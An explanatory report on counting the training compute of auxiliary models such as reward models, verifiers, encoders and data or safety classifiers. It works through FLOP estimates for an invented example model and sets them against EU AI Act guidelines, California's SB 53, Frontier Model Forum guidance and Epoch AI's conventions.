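# Counting the training compute of auxiliary models: reward models, verifiers, encoders and classifiers

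## What auxiliary models do and how compute is measured

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into producing an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Researchers care about training compute because it loosely tracks how capable a model will be, and because a developer can work it out before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives both as reasons to use it in regulation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

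Developers of frontier models use other models, called auxiliary models, alongside the main model, which is the one whose compute they report. Some auxiliary models sort the training documents, some turn images into input that a language model can read, some score the main model's answers, and some detect harmful content. They all use compute too, and people disagree about how much of it should count toward the main model's total.

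### From raw data to a deployed model

A language model is a network of numerical weights, or parameters, that processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). During training, software feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents a complete, current pipeline for six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest of the six is a useful example of the order in which training steps happen.

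Developers collect more text than they use, and many filter it with a classifier, usually a small model that scores each document for quality or topic. The classifier processes the documents it rejects as well as those it keeps, so its compute depends on the size of the collection, not the size of the final training set. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, gives both sizes for pretraining: a pool of 9 trillion tokens, counted after cleaning, and a training mix of 6 trillion. Safety classifiers can also remove dangerous material at this stage, before the main model learns from it.

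Other auxiliary models generate training data, though regulators deal with their output under a separate heading. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, including worked reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems. Generating 10 trillion tokens once would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP for each billion active parameters in the generator.

Pretraining comes next and takes most of the compute. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token. The K2-Horizon flagship trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained the same way on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. Developers call this second phase mid-training. It also increased the length of text the model can handle from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

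A model that accepts pictures or sound also needs an encoder, a network that turns an image or a recording into vectors (lists of numbers) that the language model can process alongside text. Erben and colleagues distinguish three ways of joining the parts: training separate models and fusing them, training everything together, or freezing some parts (leaving their weights unchanged) while training the rest. If everything is trained together, the main model's total already includes the encoder's operations. It is less obvious how to count the compute already used elsewhere to train an encoder that the developer brings in finished.

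After pretraining, the model can continue a text but is not yet good at answering people the way they want, so it goes through preference training. In this stage, a reward model, which gives a numerical score to another model's output, stands in for human judges. The main model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the software adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later part of the pipeline, takes its scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an openly available reward model with 8 billion parameters that started out as the language model Qwen3-8B.

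Reasoning training runs a similar loop on harder tasks. The main model makes an attempt, called a rollout, which may be a long chain of written reasoning or a series of actions such as web searches. A verifier scores the result, and the update makes successful attempts more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of its flagship model this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged their weights into one model.

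A verifier need not be a model. For tasks that are easy to check, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used simple rules and test cases, which add almost nothing to a FLOP count. For tasks that are hard to check, it replaced the older kind of reward model, which returns only a number, with a generative one that reasons about the answer before grading it. This change matters a good deal for compute because the older kind reads each answer once, while a generative verifier may also write thousands of tokens about each of many rollouts.

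At deployment, the last stage, many developers run a safety classifier alongside the finished model to catch harmful prompts and outputs. Screening users' traffic adds nothing to the compute used to build the main model, because its training is already over, although the developer may have trained the classifier months earlier.

### Counting operations: 2N, 4N and 6N

There are two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model's design and the amount of training data, and the other from the chips used for training.

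The first way is to count the operations each weight requires. When a token passes through the network, a weight multiplies one incoming number and the network adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. *Estimation*, the method notes for the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI models, also counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, to match how chip speeds are usually stated. A forward pass (running the network from input to output) therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of weights in use.

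N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token, so N is 49 billion.

Training adds a backward pass. The network's output misses the target by some amount, and the software computes a gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and size of change that would reduce the error. Working back from the output, every layer needs two calculations:

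- One carries the error signal through the layer's weights to the layer before it. This costs 2N across the network.
- The other combines that signal with the inputs the layer received on the forward pass, to find how each of its own weights should change. This costs another 2N.

So the backward pass costs 4N, twice the forward pass, and training costs 6N per token. Over D tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

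The same derivation applies to frozen weights. They need no gradients of their own, so the second calculation drops out. The first is still needed if weights nearer the input are being trained, because the error signal has to pass through the frozen part to reach them. The frozen part then takes 2N operations forward and 2N back, or 4N in total. Erben and colleagues give the same figure, four operations instead of six. If no weights nearer the input are being trained, the frozen part needs only its forward pass, 2N.

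*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a system in which both cases occur. The image encoder and the language model are frozen, and training updates only the adapter of about 50 million parameters that links them. The encoder comes before the adapter, so it takes 2N FLOP per token. The language model comes after the adapter and takes 4N, because the error signal must travel back from its output through the whole model to reach the adapter. Freezing a language model of 32 billion parameters therefore saves only a third of its training compute per token, even though more than 99% of the weights never change.

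When several passes process the same text, their compute per token also adds up. Generating a rollout takes a forward pass (2N FLOP per token) and learning from it takes a full training pass (6N), for a total of 8N per token. Erben and colleagues also get 8N per token for a preference-training run on Tülu 405B, an open model from AllenAI, but there the 2N is for a frozen copy of the earlier model that computes reference probabilities. Over 150 million tokens, the run takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly five orders of magnitude less than the model's earlier training.

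| What a network of N active parameters does | FLOP per token |
|---|---|
| Reads, scores or generates text | 2N |
| Stays frozen, with nothing nearer the input learning | 2N |
| Stays frozen, with learning weights nearer the input | 4N |
| Trains on existing data | 6N |
| Generates a rollout and then trains on it | 8N |

These approximations omit most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others. That compute grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. They recommend more detailed formulas if training moves mainly to sequences above 100,000 tokens.

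Some parameter counts leave out a language model's final matrix, which converts its internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This omission matters more for small models. Including the matrix would raise the active parameter count of the K2-Horizon flagship by 6.5% and that of its 3.7-billion-parameter sibling by 17%. Auxiliary models tend to be small, so it is worth checking which count a developer has published.

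### Counting by hardware

The second method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI estimates it at around 30–50% for large training runs, and Erben and colleagues at 20–60%.

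The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, applies the method to an unnamed language model with one billion parameters. The developer reported 370,000 hours of use on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

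(The Commission gives 6.5.) This result seems high by the other method. At six operations per parameter per token, a model of this size would have to train on about 110 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times the largest dataset in the Commission's list of small models. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilization, or the hours cover more than the model's own passes, such as running a larger model to teach it, but the total alone is not enough to tell which.

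Chip-hours count everything that ran on the cluster, including auxiliary models that shared it, intermediate results that the software computed twice to save memory, and training that the developer later discarded. Discarded training is not rare. During pretraining of the K2-Horizon flagship, the team rolled the model back to an earlier saved state 40 times. The largest rollback, of 4,217 steps at 34 million tokens each, discarded about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, close to 1% of pretraining. The formula 6 × N × D omits such losses if D covers only the tokens on the path to the final model.

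Erben and colleagues compared the hardware method with operation counting on 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A difference that large would hide an auxiliary model that adds 5% to the total. The hardware method is still a good check on total compute, but measuring the compute of one auxiliary model requires an operation count, unless the developer runs that model on separate chips.

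### The three costs of an auxiliary model

An auxiliary model's compute can mean any of three amounts, each used at a different time. Own training compute is used to train the auxiliary model for its task. Running compute is used to run it while the main model is being built. Inherited compute had already been used to train the pretrained model it started from.

The reward model in *Rufus-Air* has all three kinds of compute. Its developers built it on Qwen3-8B, a general language model, so it inherits that model's training compute. They then trained it to score answers, which is own training compute. The Rufus-Air team only ran the reward model over the answers their main model wrote, which is running compute, at 2N per token.

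The three amounts can differ greatly. Suppose a developer turns the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model into a reward model by training it on a hypothetical 1 billion tokens of rated answers, then has it score a hypothetical 10 billion tokens. The own training compute is 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 10^9, or about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The running compute is 2 × 7 × 10^9 × 10^10, or 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. But the K2 Team pretrained the starting model on 22 trillion tokens, so the inherited compute is about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, some 5,000 times the other two together. An instruction to "count the reward model" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which amounts to include. Inherited compute can also be double counted, because a hundred projects can start from the same pretrained model, which was pretrained only once.

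DeepSeek-V4 does not fit neatly into these categories because the main model acts as its own judge. The judge inherits no compute beyond the pretraining that the total already includes. The developers apply reinforcement learning to the judging itself, so training the judge and training the main model are one process, and it is hard to say whether to count those operations under the judge or the main model. The compute for running the judge is easier to identify, since it comes from the tokens that the model reads and writes while judging.

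### The example model

Public reports rarely give every number that a full account needs, so the calculations for each kind of helper use an invented model. All of its figures are assumptions. The example model has 50 billion active parameters, and its developer pretrains it on 25 trillion tokens:

6 × 50 × 10^9 × 25 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Reasoning training follows, on 200 million rollouts of 20,000 tokens each. That is 4 trillion tokens, at 8N per token:

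8 × 50 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^12 = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's line of 10^25.

The example's size is realistic for 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, comes to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining alone, and the K2-Horizon flagship to about 2.1 × 10^24. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes an open model with 104 billion active parameters, twice as many as the example. The division between stages is harder to check. Reasoning training makes up 18% of the example's total. Erben and colleagues cite a split of roughly 20 to 80 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but warn that this single case may not be representative.

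The example leaves out mid-training, fine-tuning on demonstrations and prompt tokens, and it assumes that the developer uses each rollout for exactly one update. A discarded rollout would take 2N FLOP per token instead of 8N, and one used for two updates would take 14N. Most importantly, the 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP includes no auxiliary compute.

That leaves the example model 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, a margin of about a tenth of its total. A generative verifier as large as the main model would use up this margin if it read and wrote a total of 45,000 tokens for each rollout. The margin is also smaller than the error the European Commission accepts in estimates, which is 30%, or three times the margin for this model.

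## What laws, industry guidance and databases count

Whether auxiliary compute would bring the example model up to the EU's threshold depends on which counting rule applies. A company that offers a model in the EU answers to the European Commission, which has published its interpretation of the AI Act. California's own law sets a threshold ten times higher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends counting principles, and Epoch AI uses its own convention in its database.

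Of these four, only the Commission mentions reward models by name. For most other auxiliary models, readers must infer from general wording whether the training compute counts, and some of that wording can be read in more than one way.

### The EU's two definitions

The EU's counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

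Paragraph 118 of the annex defines training compute in two ways. For most general-purpose models, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models, it is the cumulative compute used for training. A provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must also use the cumulative figure to determine whether its model has systemic risk. The provider of the example model must therefore calculate this figure even if it turns out to be below 10^25 FLOP.

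The narrower meaning matters less for frontier models. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The example model used 91 times that much compute, so counting its auxiliary models cannot change its classification. The FAQ of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, also describes the 10^23 threshold in terms of cumulative compute, which does not match the annex.

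According to the European Commission's AI Office FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, that threshold would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A long round of reasoning training with a large verifier could come near it, and the company would then have to decide whether to count the verifier's compute.

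The term "cumulative compute" comes from the Act itself. Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, defines it as covering activities and methods intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission thinks methods change too quickly for a complete list to be possible, so it gives a general rule that providers should account for all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

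Two rules count compute spent on other models. If a developer builds a model by combining or integrating existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts. An image encoder that the developer loads into the main model fits this wording, even if another company trained it. If the main model trains on synthetic data that is not public, the compute used to generate that data also counts, including the forward passes for samples the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts.

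The annex also has a list of compute that providers need not include:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments
- training the parent models used in distillation, where one model learns from another's output
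- training "auxiliary model(s) such as value functions or reward models"
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory

A value function uses a partly written answer to predict how well the finished answer will score. Some reinforcement-learning methods use these predictions to make updates to the model less noisy.

The Commission says the items on this list are examples and may change. The wording "need not" also lets the provider choose, so two companies could both follow the annex and report different totals for identical models.

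### Training a reward model and running it

The exemption covers compute used to train an auxiliary model. That clearly includes the model's own training compute, and very likely its inherited compute, because pretraining is also training. The rule on integrated weights does not require counting this compute for a reward model, because a reward model's weights never become part of the main model.

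This reading matters because the 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP that a reward model inherits from the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model would, if counted, put the example model just over the threshold, even without the compute used to score answers.

The compute used to run a reward model is not on the list of exemptions. Under the general rule it should count, because the reward model's scores determine which answers the update makes more likely. Running it therefore contributes to the main model's capabilities, and arguably directly to its parameter updates. For synthetic data, the European Commission exempts the training of the parent model but counts the forward passes that produce the data. Treating a reward model the same way would mean exempting its training but counting the compute it uses to score answers.

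Counting running compute is the better reading, but it is still an inference. The Commission presents its exemptions only as examples, so the absence of running compute from the list does not prove that it counts. A provider could also argue that scoring resembles evaluation, which is exempt. But the exemption is for purely diagnostic work, and a score used to change the model's weights does more than diagnose. Under this reading, if a developer uses one verifier both to grade rollouts and to test saved versions of the model, only the grading would count, so the developer should log the two uses separately.

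The Commission's example of 100 samples leaves a similar gap. The annex covers the compute used to generate the samples but doesn't mention the compute used to pick the best 10. Suppose a reward model with 8 billion parameters reads every sample from a generator with 50 billion. Both use 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so selection adds 16% to the compute used for generation. The general rule suggests that this should count too.

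The exemption holds "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". That phrase is hard to apply to a verifier that shares the main model's weights, because training the verifier also updates the main model.

### Data filters and safety filters

The annex does not mention data filtering. Training a quality classifier is probably exempt, since the annex introduces value functions and reward models with "such as", which leaves room for other auxiliary models. Running the classifier probably counts, because the general rule covers all compute that contributes to capabilities, and developers filter text to make the model more capable. By analogy with discarded synthetic samples, the compute used to classify rejected documents should count too.

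The inference is weaker for filters than for reward models. A reward model's score is used directly to calculate changes to the main model's weights, whereas a filter only affects which documents the main model is later trained on. Filtering is also not among the examples in recital 111.

Some filtering compute may be left out of the count for other reasons. Experiments to choose between filters are exempt if they help only through what staff learn from them. A developer may also download public text that someone else has filtered. The European Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, and a developer is just as unlikely to find out how much compute someone else's classifier used. But the exemption covers only synthetic data, so it would have to be extended to include filtered data.

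Safety classifiers do not fit the recital well, because it covers activities intended to enhance capabilities, and a classifier that removes instructions for making weapons from the training data takes a capability away. On that reading, the compute used to run the classifier does not count. If a single classifier checks documents for both quality and danger, the provider has no rule for dividing its compute between the two purposes. Compute used to screen users' prompts after release does not count, because the recital covers only activities before deployment.

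### What the 30% margin allows

Providers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If they report 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from 6.4 × 10^24 to 11.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the estimate could be acceptable even if the model had crossed the threshold.

The margin probably does not allow a provider to leave out a verifier that it knows would add 12%, enough to put the example model over the threshold. The European Commission gives the margin because precise estimates can be difficult to obtain, for instance before training is complete. A provider that already has an operation count for its verifier does not have that difficulty. The Commission also expects providers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty in their estimates.

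The provider can also choose a different method for each part of the estimate, such as chip-hours for pretraining and operation counts for everything else. This helps with auxiliary models because chip-hours for a whole cluster may include reward-model training and recomputed results, which are both exempt.

Timing makes the estimate harder. In the AI Office's FAQ, the European Commission asks providers to estimate cumulative compute before a large pretraining run begins. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. For a model as close to the threshold as the one in the example, the estimate has to include compute for verifiers that the developer may not run for months. The Commission treats all versions that a provider later develops from one pretraining run as the same model. Another round of reasoning training after release, and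 the compute used to run its verifiers, would therefore presumably add to the existing total.

### From the 2025 draft to the rules in 2026

The European Commission added the exemption for reward models in its July text, after its first proposal had suggested the opposite. The Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), which opened in April, proposed to count activities that were part of the training or fed directly into it, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of training. That method usually involves training a reward model, so a provider could reasonably have concluded that reward-model training counted.

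Data filtering was harder to classify under the draft. The AI Office wanted to exclude activities before the large pretraining run, such as prototyping and small test runs. A filtering classifier runs before pretraining, but its output feeds directly into training. Developers also generate synthetic pretraining data before the run, and the draft counted that, so timing alone cannot have determined what was excluded. The final annex replaced both tests with the broader rule about contributing to capabilities.

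The draft counted integrated weights, as the final version does. The AI Office proposed in the draft to accept approximations that changed the result by less than 5%, which would have let a provider leave out small items. The final version's 30% margin applies instead to the accuracy of the whole estimate. The draft also assumed that pretraining made up the vast majority of cumulative compute. Pretraining's share is 82% in the example model, and running a verifier would lower it further.

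The annex does not seem to have changed in 2026. In May the European Commission still gave 18 July 2025 as the guidelines' publication date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, gives two other dates for them, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but describes the same 10^23 criterion as the 2025 text. It also covers the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act that month. None of the changes the summary lists, which include a delay to the rules on high-risk systems, affects the compute threshold.

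The AI Office's FAQ does not settle the question of running compute either. In the April 2026 version, the Commission refers providers to the annex and repeats two of the annex's rules: generating non-public synthetic data counts, and training the parent model does not. The FAQ's answer on calculating compute does not cover reward models, verifiers or classifiers.

The 10^25 threshold itself is less settled. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on a press report about an internal note, listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold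 a looming test* (2026) that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

In May 2026 the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* still gave the threshold as 10^25 and described it as under review. The August version of the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions the Commission's power to change the threshold but doesn't report a change. If the Commission raised it to, say, 10^26, the treatment of auxiliary compute would no longer matter for the example model, but it would matter for models about ten times larger.

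### California and other US states

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

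This definition is much shorter than the EU's annex and has no provisions on auxiliary models, synthetic data or acceptable error. The phrase "shall include" sets a minimum, so an item the definition doesn't list could still count.

Under California's law, the strongest case for counting auxiliary compute is for scoring rollouts, because scoring is a step in reinforcement learning and the law counts computing for reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether training the reward model counts, since that training also serves reinforcement learning but produces a different model. Encoders are also hard to classify because the definition describes a single foundation model that a developer trains and then modifies, while an image encoder may come from a separate training run at another company. Data filtering could be part of the original training run or a step before it.

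These gaps make no difference for the example model. Its training compute is one-eleventh of California's threshold, so its auxiliary models would need to use ten times as much compute as the main model to reach it. The gaps could matter to a developer planning a run close to 10^26, because the law also covers developers that have started training and intend to use that much compute. A covered developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

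By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. It must consider how simple the test is, whether developers can apply it before training, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour counting only a few items. An outsider can estimate pretraining compute from published parameter and token counts, but can hardly check how many tokens a private verifier has processed.

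New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate large frontier developers. To count compute under either law, a developer should use that law's definition rather than California's.

### The Frontier Model Forum's end-to-end test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute treats an auxiliary model and the model it supports as one model only if they have been through at least some end-to-end training, in which the parts learn together as a single system. If a developer combines separately trained models and then trains the result further to integrate them, the brief treats them as one model and counts all the compute. Models that work together but have never trained together, such as a chat model and a separate safety filter, each have their own total.

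An encoder passes this test if the developer attaches it to a language model and trains the two together. It is less clear whether an encoder passes when both networks stay frozen and the developer trains only a small adapter between them, as in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. The wording "at least partially" end-to-end probably covers that case, since the developer is still training the combined system to integrate its parts.

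A reward model normally fails the test. It scores each answer, but the error signal does not travel back through its weights or change them. Its training compute would therefore stay out of the main model's total, as it does under the EU's annex. The two approaches could differ on value functions, which the Commission exempts by name. Some developers build a value function as an extra output on the main model and train both together, which looks like end-to-end training.

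The test determines which models belong together, but it does not settle whether to count the compute used to run a verifier, a separate model that reads rollouts to help train the main model. The closest principle concerns recomputation, which the Frontier Model Forum excludes because it saves memory without making the model more capable. A verifier's work does make the model more capable, so that reason for exclusion does not apply, but this is only weak support for counting the compute.

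The Forum also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Its examples are small parts of a network, such as embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and normalisation layers. If omitting a whole auxiliary model also counts as an approximation, the tolerance is large. For the example model, 5% is about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to process 28 trillion tokens, or seven times the number in all the rollouts from the example's reasoning training.

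But this allowance has to cover every approximation in the estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, leaving out most of the attention compute changed the estimate by about 6%, which would use up the allowance before the developer omitted any auxiliary model.

### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI needs comparable figures for many models, often with incomplete information about how developers trained them. Its training-compute figures include "pretrained base models used as components". An encoder built into a multimodal model fits that description.

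Epoch AI records fine-tuning in a separate column when developers describe a phase as fine-tuning, or when a distinct phase clearly starts from a pretrained model. Reasoning training could meet the second condition, so anyone comparing a database entry with a legal threshold should check both columns. For the example model, the difference is 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The method notes contain no rule for reward models, verifiers or data filters. These models are not components of the finished model, so their training probably isn't counted. It is less clear whether the compute used to run them counts, but most entries are too uncertain for it to make a visible difference. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it is likely to be within a factor of three of the true value. For the example model, that range would be 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The "Likely" label allows a factor of ten, and "Speculative"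 a factor of about 31.

When a developer has published very little, Epoch AI may estimate compute from benchmark scores. Such an estimate can indirectly reflect auxiliary compute, because a compute-intensive verifier that improves the main model's scores also raises the estimate, even though no one decided that the verifier should count.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* criticises the way regulators count compute. It lists reward models, distillation and synthetic data among the methods that often go uncounted, although they can use significant compute and improve capabilities. This criticism only partly applies to the EU's current guidelines, which count the generation of non-public synthetic data. They may also count the scoring of rollouts, but that depends on the inference that they include the compute used to run auxiliary models.

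### Verdicts by type of auxiliary model

In this table, "stated" means the wording covers the case directly, "inferred" means the answer follows from a general rule or an analogy, and "unclear" means there is no firm basis for an answer. The EU answers are for cumulative training compute.

| Auxiliary compute | European Commission | State of California | Frontier Model Forum | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
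| Encoder built into the main model: earlier training | Counted (stated) | Unclear | Counted if joint training follows (stated) | Counted (stated) |
| Reward model: own training | Left out (stated) | Unclear | Left out (inferred) | Left out (inferred) |
| Reward model: inherited compute | Left out (inferred) | Unclear | Left out (inferred) | Left out (inferred) |
| Value function: own training | Left out (stated) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
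| Separate generative verifier: own training and inherited compute | Left out (inferred) | Unclear | Left out (inferred) | Left out (inferred) |
| Reward model or verifier: running during training | Counted (inferred) | Counted (inferred) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Data-filtering classifier: own training | Left out (inferred) | Unclear | Left out (inferred) | Left out (inferred) |
| Data-filtering classifier: running | Counted (inferred) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
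| Safety classifier for training data: running | Left out (inferred) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Separate safety classifier for users' traffic: training and running | Left out (inferred) | Left out (inferred) | Left out (stated) | Left out (inferred) |

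## Arguments for and against counting auxiliary training

Most of the answers in that table are inferred or unclear, so a developer often has to choose a counting rule and defend it. Two published proposals could serve as that rule, and they can give very different totals. Erben and colleagues, in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, would count computation that contributes to the main model's updates and leave out most work that other projects could reuse. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly everything a project used in developing its final system.

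Neither proposal is law, and the study does not represent the Commission's position. The study's criterion matches the narrower of the EU annex's two definitions, so a provider can use it for the 10^25 threshold only in cases that the annex's broader rule does not cover.

### The Joint Research Centre's two questions

Erben and colleagues start from inclusion by default. Computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model counts, and a developer needs a reason to leave any of it out. For doubtful cases they ask:

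- Does the computation directly update the final model's weights?
- Does it create inputs that are specific to this model because they depend on its current state?

One yes is enough for the computation to count.

The study's test includes the question about current state because much of training compute isn't spent updating weights. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training the network on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only weight updates would miss 99.8% of the total. The search counts under the test because its results depended on how well the network played at the time and would be much less useful for training a different network.

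The test excludes the training compute of a frozen reward model, which the developer finished training before reinforcement learning began. That training changed the reward model's weights rather than the main model's, and it did not depend on anything the main model had written. The test also excludes the reward model's inherited compute. It counts the compute used for scoring, because the reward model reads answers that the main model has just produced and the scores go into the next update. For the hypothetical reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, the test would count the 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP of scoring and exclude about 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

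A developer may instead retrain the reward model during the run, because the main model has started to write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Each round of retraining uses the main model's latest answers, so it depends on the main model's current state. The study does not cover this case, but it does cover generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fakes and another learns to detect them, each training against the other. Erben and colleagues count both training and running compute for these networks. By the same reasoning, every retraining of the reward model counts. Its original training still does not, since the main model had no influence on it.

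For a reusable filter, such as a classifier that scores documents once before pretraining, the answer to both of the test's questions is no. The filter's scores would be the same whichever model the developer went on to train. The study treats this work like the creation of a standard dataset and excludes it. The answer changes if the filter selects documents based on the main model's current weaknesses. This technique, called active learning, is among those the study counts. For an ordinary filter, the test gives a lower total than the likely reading of the EU annex, which includes the compute used to run the filter.

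Reusability is hard to define, though. In Erben and colleagues' example of preference training, a separate model grades answers before training starts. They class the stored grades as reusable data, even when an earlier version of the main model wrote the answers. If the same separate model graded the same answers during reinforcement learning, the grading would count toward training compute. The computation is the same either way, so a developer could lower its total by grading in advance wherever its method allowed.

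The study's annex, a short guide for providers, does not fully agree with the main text:

- **Scoring.** The annex lists rewards among the training signals that count. But it also lets a provider exclude operations that do not directly update the final weights, and scoring an answer does not. It gives two further conditions for exclusion without explaining whether an operation must meet one of the three or all of them. The two questions, which the annex repeats, are a better guide because they address ambiguous techniques specifically.
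- **Synthetic data.** Both parts leave out the compute for generating it. The main text concedes that recital 111 of the AI Act names synthetic data generation as an activity that counts, while the annex only refers the reader back to that discussion.
- **Averaging.** The study asks for a hardware estimate and an operation count. The main text combines them with a geometric mean and the annex with a harmonic mean. This hardly matters. If the example model's hardware estimate were 1.4 times its operation count, the results would be 1.08 × 10^25 and 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and either would put the model over the EU threshold before its developer had counted any auxiliary model.

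Erben and colleagues would limit paperwork by letting a provider skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. They chose 20% because it is slightly more than the error that remains after averaging the two estimates. They also argue that an error of this size matters little because thresholds separate models by factors of ten. That is reasonable for most models, but for the example model 20% is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, twice its distance from the threshold, so a verifier large enough to push it over the threshold could go untracked.

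### Counting everything upstream

Casper and colleagues want accounting rules that developers cannot easily game, that do not discourage work on reducing risk, and that different companies and jurisdictions can apply consistently. They would count all compute upstream of the final system. Upstream compute includes a frozen reward model's own training and the pretraining of the model it started from.

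The main exemption is for open resources. *Rufus-Air* used a reward model that anyone can download, so its total would include the compute for scoring but not for training that model. A company that built an equally good reward model and kept it private would have to count the training as well. The argument for treating them differently is that every competitor can use a public model, so it gives no project a special advantage, and a team that downloads one may be unable to find out how much compute went into it.

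The exemption could determine whether the example model's total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Suppose its reward model started from a private model that took as much compute to pretrain as the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model. The upstream rule would then put the total just over 10^25 FLOP. If the reward model started from K2-Horizon instead, the same amount of inherited compute would be exempt because K2-Horizon is public. If it started from the example model's own pretrained weights, the total would already include the compute used to pretrain them.

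Casper and colleagues add a six-month exception to the exemption for published models. Without some time limit, a developer could publish its reward model one day, use it the next, and leave the training compute out of its count.

| Computation | Joint Research Centre's test | Upstream rule |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model: scoring during reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Frozen reward model: own training | Left out | Counts unless the reward model is open |
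| Frozen reward model: inherited compute | Left out | Counts unless the starting model is open |
| Reward model retrained on the main model's latest answers: the retraining | Counts | Counts |
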